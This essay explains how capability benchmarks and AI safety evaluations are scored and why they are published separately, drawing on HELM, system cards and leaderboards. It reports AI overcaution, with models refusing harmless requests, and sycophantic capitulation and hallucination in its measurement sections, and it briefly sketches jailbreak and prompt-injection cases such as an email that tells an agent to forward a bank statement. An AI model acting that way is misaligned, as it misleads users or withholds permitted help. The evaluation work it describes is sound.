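# Why AI capability benchmarks and safety evaluations are reported separately, and what a combined score would add

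## What do capability benchmarks and safety evaluations measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or actions on a computer in reply to instructions. People choosing between models can consult two kinds of test. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by how many a model does correctly. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves acceptably, including when someone tries to make it misbehave. Both usually produce a percentage, but by quite different procedures.

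### How a capability benchmark produces a number

Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 chemistry questions with known answers. A tester sends each question to the model, a grader compares each reply with the reference answer, and if 150 replies match, the model scores 75%. If the answer is a number or a letter, the grader can be a few lines of code. For programming tasks, it is usually a set of automatic tests that the model's code must pass. For longer answers, it is often another language model that uses a reference answer or a list of criteria. A leaderboard lists models in order of their scores.

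Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers, combines nine benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", as its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. One of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes all of that task's tests, and the firm averages the results of three runs of the full set. Another benchmark, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 difficult exam questions, and an OpenAI model grades the answers. Most of the scoring is "pass@1", meaning the model must be right on its first attempt. The index is a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. These weights are a judgement, and different weights could change the ranking of models with close scores.

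### How testers measure four kinds of misbehaviour

Safety evaluations vary more in form than capability benchmarks do. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) combines five existing tests. The smallest is a list of 100 plainly unsafe requests, and the largest is a set of 58,492 questions about social bias. Jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy and hallucination each have their own kind of test.

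A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model may refuse a plain request for help forging a doctor's prescription. A tester then sends 100 reworked versions of the request, and a grader decides whether each reply gives the help. If 12 do, the attack success rate is 12%. More generally, the attack success rate is the share of attacks on which the model does what the attacker wants, or the share of targets on which it does so within a stated number of attempts.

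The choice of that grader can greatly change the result. Early studies often searched the reply for particular strings of text, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). Others reused software built to detect toxic content, which is a poor fit because a reply can be offensive without answering the request, or dangerous but politely worded. More recent work tends to use a capable language model as the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran one type of attack against three downloadable models. Keyword matching gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while a model judge gave 2.7%. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Two published jailbreak rates are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same grader and allowed the same number of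 tries.

Another approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For the weakest of four models, a jailbreak that worked in every area tested cost an estimated $58. The testers found no such jailbreak for the two strongest models and put the likely cost above $14,000.

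In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Agents are models that can take actions such as sending messages or editing files. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statement to a stranger. If the test uses a simulated mailbox, a short program can check whether the agent sent the statement. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports three figures for such tests: the attack success rate, the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts works, and "utility", which is the agent's success at the user's real tasks. It reports utility both with and without injected instructions, because an agent under attack may resist the attacker and still fail at the user's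 task.

The number of attempts also matters here. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

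Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The common test has a question, an answer, a scripted objection and a second answer. For instance, a model correctly answers that 17 times 24 is 408, the user objects that it is 398, and the tester records the model's second answer. The usual metric is the flip rate, which *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of correct first answers that the model abandons for a wrong one. The paper also reports a recovery rate, the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects under the same pressure. The two small models in that study abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

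Not every publication makes this separation. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. The study also replays every conversation without the user's objection, because models sometimes change an answer without any pressure. Only the flips in excess of that baseline are an effect of the objection.

Hallucination is the invention of facts. Asked in what year a small Norwegian harbour got its lighthouse, a model that does not know can say so, or it can name a year. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, the hallucination test that Artificial Analysis runs, tell each model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a), which gives two scores:

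accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula takes only the questions the model did not answer correctly and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. With 40 correct replies out of 100, 5 partial, 33 wrong and 22 abstentions, accuracy is 40% and the hallucination rate is 33/60, or 55%. This rate is easily confused with the share of all replies that are wrong, which in the example is 33%.

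A more accurate model can also have a higher hallucination rate. In the first results, from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. These rates imply that GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%.

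### Why a refusal rate alone is meaningless

A program that replies "I can't help with that" to every input is useless, but it would get a perfect score on each of the tests above if judged by failure rate alone. No jailbreak or injected instruction would change its reply, and it would never give in to a user or invent a fact.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) gives this problem as the reason the firm's new Safety Index counts answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. The problem also affects hallucination scores. Jackson and colleagues' combined score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, but a model that declined every question would still have come fourth out of 36.

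The standard remedy is to measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, alongside the refusal of harmful ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, then made small edits to turn them into 200 unsafe counterparts. A question about how to kill a Python process (that is, to stop a running program) has a twin about how to kill a person. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both alike, and so will a model that answers anything. Human annotators read every reply. These are the shares of questions that each model refused outright:

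| Model and set-up | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its original prompt is the safest system in the table if judged only by the right-hand column. But it also refused more than a third of the harmless questions, including 24 of the 25 that were harmless because of their setting, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. GPT-4 refused nearly as many of the unsafe questions but only about a sixth as many of the harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to alarming words rather than the meaning of the sentence.

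The models in the table are old, and the test's questions have dated more than its paired design. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the test as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched near the top.

### A model and the product built on it

Two rows of that table describe the same Mistral model and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions that whoever runs the model places before the conversation. That difference raised the refusal rate for unsafe questions from 23.5% to 87.5%, so each figure applies to the model in a particular set-up rather than to Mistral in general.

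Commercial products add safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do. Refusal training changes the model itself. The input and output filters and the monitoring are separate software, so somebody who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its internal parameters) can run it without them.

For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis sends requests to each proprietary model through the maker's own service, and runs open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This is meant to copy what a motivated attacker would face, and it seems right for that purpose. But the ranking then mixes products that include their safeguards with models run without safety classifiers, so a gap between two scores may come more from the filters than from the models. Filters affect capability scores less. Artificial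 Analysis notes in its methodology that a model's score can drop when a provider blocks a question, but it considers the effect immaterial.

### Comparing two rankings

Once the same models have both a capability score and a safety score, one can check whether the two put them in the same order. The tool for this is rank correlation, a number from −1 to +1. At +1 the orders are identical, at −1 one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 a model's place in one ranking gives almost no information about its place in the other. Here are five invented models:

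| Model | Capability score | Attack success rate | Capability rank | Resistance rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 12% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 76% | 4% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71% | 31% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 64% | 9% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 55% | 20% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The model with the lowest attack success rate ranks first for resistance. The most common version of the measure, Spearman's rho, uses only the ranks. With no ties, it is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 14 and n is 5, so rho is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The more capable models tend to be more resistant, but the tendency is weak, and the third most capable model is the easiest to attack.

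With so few models, the figure is unreliable. If model A's attack success rate were 3% instead of 12%, rho would rise to 0.7. If the resistance ranks were assigned at random, 41 of the 120 possible orders would give a rho of 0.3 or more. Rho also depends only on rank order, so a gap of one percentage point between adjacent models counts as much as a gap of thirty.

Even two tests of sycophancy can rank models differently. Huang and Zhang compared ten models under two kinds of pushback on moral questions: the user either asserts the opposite view or merely disputes the answer. Different wordings of the same kind of pushback ranked the models similarly, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88. The average correlation between the two kinds was −0.01. A claim that capable models are more, or less, sycophantic therefore needs to specify the test.

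For most well-known models, somebody has measured both capability and at least one of these forms of misbehaviour, but few publications report the two results together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, found that almost all developers of leading models publish results on shared capability benchmarks, but most entries in its matching table of safety and responsibility benchmarks were empty. Even an organisation that runs both kinds of test may report the results separately. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs both for a public dashboard with one leaderboard for text, one for vision and a third for risks, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

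## How separately are the results published?

The best count of who publishes what comes from two tables in Stanford HAI's index. Both list the same seven models, all released in 2025, against nine benchmarks, with a tick wherever the developer reported a result. The first table covers capability, with benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software for the model to fix). The second covers safety and responsibility. It includes StrongREJECT, which tests jailbreaks, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers. The ticks add up as follows:

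| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

The capability table has 27 empty cells and the safety table has 58. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two safety results. GPT-5.2's only safety result is on StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. At most one of the nine safety benchmarks therefore has results for two models, and none has results for three, while the average capability benchmark has results for four. Grok 4.1 has no results in either table, so its missing safety results don't suggest a particular reluctance to publish them.

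The second table is only a rough measure, though. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A higher score on either means that a model is more capable and possibly more dangerous, not that it behaves better. The tests are also old for these models. BBQ dates from 2021 and several others from 2024, so a developer may have moved on to newer or private tests.

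An empty cell therefore means only that the developer published no result on that test. Stanford HAI likewise notes that the leading developers run internal evaluations and attack their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely disclose results on a shared set of benchmarks that outsiders could use for comparison. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the index also reported this gap.

### Two releases from November 2026

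The models in those tables are now about a year old, so two recent releases better show current practice. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. Each company published an announcement for customers and a system card, the document in which a developer reports tests of a model at release.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of 14 benchmarks that compares the model with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmarks include tests of coding, business workflows, robotics and chart reading. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The table has no rows for jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy or hallucination. The page describes the model's safeguards in words and refers readers to the system card for safety results.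 Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also covers performance in one section and safety and alignment in another.

OpenAI arranges its material similarly. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, then safety and alignment, and then pricing. The system card is on a separate website, the Deployment Safety Hub. OpenAI has followed this practice for at least a year. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the safety of GPT-5.2, refers readers to the company's blog for a description of the models themselves.

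The two kinds of result appear closest together in system cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), follows Anthropic's card chapter by chapter. It starts with dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, then covers cybersecurity, safeguards, harmlessness, the model's safety as an agent (including prompt injection), and alignment, with honesty as a subsection. Anthropic also refers readers to the card for the methods behind the product page's benchmark table, so the same document covers both kinds of test, in separate chapters.

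OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is similar. Its capability chapters cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning a model's ability to advance AI research. A chapter on safeguards follows. Of these abilities, OpenAI advertises only cybersecurity in the launch post. The company compares the abilities with danger thresholds called "High" and "Critical", and the outcome affects how strong the safeguards need to be. "Capability" in a system card may therefore refer to quite different tests from "capability" on a leaderboard.

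The chapters can also be far apart. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), coverage of jailbreaks starts on page 13, prompt injection on page 15, hallucinations on page 19 and alignment on page 20. The chapter assessing dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. None of the chapters on the model's behaviour has a heading for sycophancy, though a test of it could appear under another name.

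The summary at the front of the GPT-6.2 card is a partial exception. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of highlights, which says that the two new models are its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks and, three items later, that OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Readers of the list learn that hacking ability rose and that resistance to jailbreaks slipped during development, but they can't rank models from it because it is prose.

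Companies sometimes publicise safety work outside the system cards. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI published a post about its safety preparations, which included training the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. On a separate safety page, OpenAI described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. Capability and safety results differ more in what they compare than in whether companies publish them. Anthropic's capability table compares its model with those of two rivals, while OpenAI's simulation compares two OpenAI models, which is of little help to somebody choosing between companies.

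### Whether the two numbers describe the same system

Capability scores in announcements and safety results in system cards often describe different models, different safeguards, or different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Comparing a score with a safety result is meaningful only if all three match.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general use, has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply for access to it. Three of the scores in the product page's Fable 5.2 column are Mythos scores, and Anthropic clearly labels them as such: 76.3% and 89.6% on two cybersecurity tests and 85.1% on a protein design test. Ordinary Fable customers should not expect that performance, because the safeguards send many questions in these fields to older Claude models.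 The one row that gives scores for both versions, a benchmark of scientific research, shows only a slight difference, with 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

Safety results can come from the less protected version too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. But most customers can only use Fable 5.1.

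Claude Opus 5.5 is a clearer case of mismatch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company tested agentic safety without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Under those conditions, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Its FrontierCode score of 45.5%, in the Fable 5.2 table, comes from a test with safeguards on. Testing without the additional safeguards is a sensible way to find out how much the model itself contributes to safety. But combining the refusal result with the coding score would describe a system that Anthropic does not sell, because the two tests were run with different safeguards.

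Safety and capability evaluations can also use different effort settings. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most usage looks like that. It ran its capability assessments at maximum effort to find the limit of the model's abilities. Both choices are reasonable, but a customer who runs the model at maximum effort gets the capability OpenAI measured without a safety figure for that setting.

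Anthropic's capability table also has mismatches. Most scores are for each model at its highest available effort, but the Gemini 4 Carbon result on FrontierCode is at medium effort, and on one of the cybersecurity tests each developer used its own set of tasks. Footnotes and labels in the table identify these mismatches next to the scores, but a reader who combines two documents has to find the discrepancies without such help.

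An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the set-up can affect results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants tested within about three weeks, all with the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model's internal parameters) but different safeguards. With the external biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, still with the filters off. Variants with full production safeguards also refused every request. On the biology benchmarks, SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. The report is one of the few publications to measure capability and safeguards together, though only for biology.

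Some independent testers now include the set-up in the model's name. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", which gives the effort setting and apparently indicates that flagged questions go to another model. The summary at the top of that page covers intelligence, speed, cost and output length, but not behaviour under attack.

### Leaderboards run by outsiders

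An independent organisation could test every model for both capability and safety in the same way, but few have done so. Stanford HAI names three influential public evaluators, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Arena, and finds that the vast majority of their evaluations concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images and other media. Artificial Analysis has since added its Safety Index.

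The Center for AI Safety's dashboard, mentioned above, comes closer to a joint report because it shows text, vision and risk results in one place. But the Risk Index is a separate leaderboard, so a reader who wants to know whether the best text models are also the least risky has to look up each model twice and compare the results by hand.

Comparing safety with capability is harder with trackers that cover only safety, such as FAR.AI's leaderboard and the Stanford AIMS page for XSTest. To learn how capable the same models are, a reader must go to a different organisation's site and check that the version, effort setting and safeguards match, which may not be clear from the model names alone.

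Stanford HAI's AI Index, which documents the gap between capability and safety reporting, also separates the two in its own layout. It reports shared capability benchmarks in the second chapter and responsible AI in the third. Within the third chapter, the hallucination results begin on page 135 and the jailbreak results are on page 169.

### Separate benchmarks for each kind of failure

Research papers divide the results even further. Most of the studies described earlier test a single form of misbehaviour, each on its own selection of models. Some also include a capability score, such as accuracy in AA-Omniscience or utility in prompt injection tests. But these studies pair one ability with one failure, and do not report jailbreaks, sycophancy and hallucination together for the same models.

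Hallucination alone has several benchmarks that are hard to combine. Stanford HAI charts two of them. In the first, the software company Vectara measures how often a model adds false information when it summarises a news article, and the rates for 15 leading models run from 1.8% to 5.4%. The second is AA-Omniscience, where the rates for 26 models in early 2026 ran from 22% to 94%. Stanford HAI warns that the scales are not directly comparable. The two charts also have no models in common, and the nearest match is DeepSeek V3.2 in one and an experimental release of it in the other. The charts therefore cannot show whether a model that summarises faithfully also admits when it does not know something.

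Tests related to sycophancy are scattered too, and a researcher who searched only for that word could easily miss KaBLE and INTIMA. KaBLE uses 13,000 questions to test whether a model can tell what somebody believes from what is true. Its developers ran it on 24 models. GPT-4o was right on 98.2% of tasks about true beliefs, but on only 64.4% when the belief was false and the user stated it in the first person. This is different from giving in to an objection, but both involve how a model handles a user who is mistaken. INTIMA, a benchmark about people who use chatbots for company, counts unwarranted agreement with the user as one of several behaviours that encourage attachment. Its developers tested four models, including Phi-4 and o3-mini, on 368 prompts.

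Results from ordinary safety tests are also reported separately from results under attack. On AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how models respond to hazardous requests, several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use. When testers added jailbreaks, every model they tested did worse. Stanford HAI lists the jailbreak results under their own heading, as a separate benchmark. A customer who saw only the first grade would know how a model responds to openly harmful requests, but very little about how it responds to attempts to trick it.

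## Why are they published separately?

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. HELM began as a joint report and later split into separate leaderboards. Its developers explained most of the changes.

### How HELM became two leaderboards

When HELM launched, Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) argued that evaluators had not addressed concerns such as fairness and disinformation "in a unified way". HELM therefore scored models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and robustness is whether it still answers well when the question changes slightly. Stanford HAI added that all the major models should face the same tests as far as possible.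 Readers could then see in one place whether an accurate model was also biased or toxic. But none of the seven metrics covers jailbreaks, prompt injection or sycophancy, so even the original HELM reported capability alongside only part of what now counts as safety.

The split came in December 2023, when *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a smaller benchmark for capabilities alone and announced that a separate benchmark, developed with the AI safety working group of the industry consortium MLCommons, would cover safety. *HELM Lite* called the original HELM "quite heavyweight". It dropped the robustness and fairness tests because they required running altered versions of each question and their results had closely followed accuracy, at least on the simple measures HELM used. It dropped calibration because many newer models no longer gave outsiders the probabilities behind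 their answers, and it dropped a test of information retrieval because it was too expensive. These cuts made room for new tests in medicine, law and translation.

Those reasons concern cost, access and redundancy. Liang and colleagues don't argue that capability and safety results should be separated on principle, although critics of "safetywashing" (passing off general capability gains as safety progress) later used similar correlations to argue for separation. The redundancy argument is also narrow, because a model's accuracy may track its ability to handle small changes to a question without tracking its resistance to jailbreaks.

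HELM Safety followed in November 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues explained that capability results were already fairly standardised, while developers each reported safety on their own narrow selection of tests. They cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024.

To show the gap, they took 24 models, chosen for their performance on popular capability benchmarks. For each one, they checked whether its developer or the benchmark's creators had published a result on five safety tests. Some results were outdated, meaning that they applied only to an earlier version of the model. The totals for each test are:

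| Safety test | Subject | Current result | Outdated result only | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests and automated jailbreaks | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal and unsafe requests | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Attempts to provoke harmful replies | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly unsafe requests | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| All five | | 17 | 9 | 94 |

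In a table of 24 models and five tests, 94 of the 120 cells were empty. Thirteen models had no results, and none had current results on more than three tests. The only results on AnthropicRedTeam were for three of Anthropic's models. Stanford HAI's tables for 2025 models show a similar gap. Kaiyom and colleagues then ran all five tests on all 24 models themselves, which filled the table but put the results on a separate leaderboard.

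Stanford CRFM (2025) added HELM Capabilities in March 2025, with tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. The project's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety separately among the flagship leaderboards. When HELM Capabilities launched, a reader could have combined the two by hand for at most seven of HELM Safety's original 24 models, because the rest were not in HELM Capabilities in the same version. None of those seven came from OpenAI or Google.

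Two other projects at Stanford CRFM suggest that the obstacle to joint reporting was not technical. HELM Arabic, from December 2025, puts six tests of language and knowledge on the same leaderboard as a safety test that uses direct and indirect attacks, and it reports a mean score for each model. CRFM also fitted one statistical model of question difficulty to the results of 183 language models on 22 datasets, which covered both capability and safety. The aim was to shorten tests by choosing the most informative questions, which would make a joint report cheaper.

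According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations.

### Average performance and repeated attacks

HELM's history explains the separation in only one project. Five broader causes are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect, because sources describe how the tests differ but rarely report that these differences led anyone to publish them separately.

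The first reason is that a capability benchmark averages over a fixed list of tasks, while a security test measures what a determined attacker can achieve. If a model fails 1% of ordinary tasks, the user loses 1% of the work, but an attacker may need only one success and can usually try again.

The earlier calculation for 100 prompt injection attempts is one case of a general formula. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

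1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table compares this model with one that is ten times as resistant:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

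A benchmark that averaged single attempts would give these models resistance scores of 99% and 99.9%, which look nearly the same, but the models differ greatly in how well they resist someone who tries 100 times.

Because real attempts aren't independent, the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a model always complies with 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. Its average compliance rate is still 1%, but an attacker who wants help with one particular request, picked at random, has a 1% chance of getting it however often they try, so the formula greatly overestimates the risk. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from refusals and their later attempts may be better. Monitoring can make it overestimate the risk, because a provider can close an account after a run of suspicious requests.

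Estimating real-world risk from a test result takes a further step. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely solely or mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They warn against reading these rates as probabilities of harm, and suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in actual use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones on one benchmark. Hateful requests are also more common, so by this formula the model would answer about six times as many of them as self-harm requests.

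An attack can also change the ranking of models. For HELM Safety, Stanford CRFM ran nine models on HarmBench, first with the ordinary prompts and then with prompts altered by an automated method to defeat refusals. Safety scores fell by about 26% on average, but the drop ranged from 10% for GPT-4o mini to 56% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo went from third place to sixth. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.77, so the ordinary ranking was a fair guide to the ranking under attack, despite some large changes. The altered prompts were a fixed set, and a person who adapted to each reply might have lowered the scores further.

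None of this prevents a joint score. A publisher could fix the number of attempts and the attacker's tools, then attack every model on the leaderboard under the same conditions. But this would be expensive, and the chosen number of attempts could affect the ranking. The result would also show only the minimum vulnerability of each model, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. HELM Safety has the same limitation, and its developers state that it cannot designate any model as safe.

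### Disagreement about the right answer

Yu and colleagues call capability benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative, meaning that a safety score depends on a judgement about harm. People often disagree about bias and persuasion, far more than chemists disagree about the answer to an exam question. In Yu and colleagues' example, somebody could reasonably judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2, despite its far greater knowledge, because GPT-5 might help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

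The same response could fail a safety evaluation and do well on a capability benchmark. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, for an email persuading strangers to give the sender their money. The email counts as a failure there, but it could get full marks on a test of persuasive writing. Kaiyom and colleagues' description of XSTest includes another debatable case. A user who has lost the keys to "my truck" asks how to start it anyway, and a model that explains how to bypass the ignition is marked wrong, though many people would consider the answer helpful.

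Careful design can remove some of the disagreement. One question in BBQ describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The passage doesn't identify the bomber, so "I don't know" is correct whatever one's politics. But choosing which groups to cover still requires judgement. BBQ covers groups protected by US anti-discrimination law, and a test written in another country might cover different ones.

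A joint score also requires deciding how bad each failure is, such as whether one leaked bank statement is worse than ten invented citations. Existing benchmarks are little help. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds, such as industry standards or earlier research.

Disagreement therefore rules out a joint score that everybody would accept as neutral, but not one with declared rules. HELM Safety took its risk categories from developers' own acceptable-use policies, which at least makes it harder for those companies to object to them. Many of the cases that matter most also leave little to dispute, such as a model that helps with a chemical weapon or abandons a correct sum because the user objected. I expect disagreement to discourage publishers mainly on bias, persuasion and politics, though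 this is an inference, because Yu and colleagues describe how the tests differ, not their publishers' motives.

### Best performance and the product as deployed

Capability testers usually want to know the most a model can do, so they give it good tools and plenty of time. Safeguard testers examine what a customer or an attacker would encounter.

HELM's capability and safety scores could at first come from different versions of a model, which made them harder to combine. Where it could, HELM Lite tested base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained as assistants. A refusal rate would have meant little for these models, since refusal training comes later. HELM Safety tested the assistant versions. By 2025 HELM Capabilities did too, so this obstacle had largely gone.

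The difference is sharpest in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or work with pathogens. To rule out a danger, a developer needs to find the model's best performance, which weak testing can hide. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the result on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

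Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time would probably be easy to improve. By the formula for repeated attempts, that model would pass 65% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore matter in capability tests as well as in attack tests, and a publisher could allow a similar number in both.

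Safeguards can also lower a capability score. Stanford CRFM's BountyBench measures how well agents find, exploit and repair security flaws in real software. One of the five agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI, refused on safety grounds 11.2% of the time, while the other four never did. The researchers suspected that Codex's strict system prompt caused the refusals. These refusals are failures for a company using the agent to test its own defences, but they may be a good sign for anyone worried about criminals using it.

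Reports do not always give enough detail to sort this out. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against a checklist called STREAM. The checklist covers which safety measures were active during a test and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. None of the three reports fully described how the testers drew out those abilities.

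A publisher could solve most of this by running ordinary capability tests and safeguard tests on the same product with the same settings. It would have to run some tests twice, so this difference makes a joint score harder to produce but not impossible. Tests of dangerous capabilities would still need their own results, because safeguards can hide the ability that testers are looking for.

### Attack sets that go stale or stay private

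All benchmarks age. When Stanford CRFM chose the tests for HELM Capabilities, it considered how recent each one was and whether it was already saturated. Attack sets have an additional weakness because a developer can train its next model to refuse the published attacks. A better score may then reflect training on those prompts, and the model could remain just as vulnerable to new ones.

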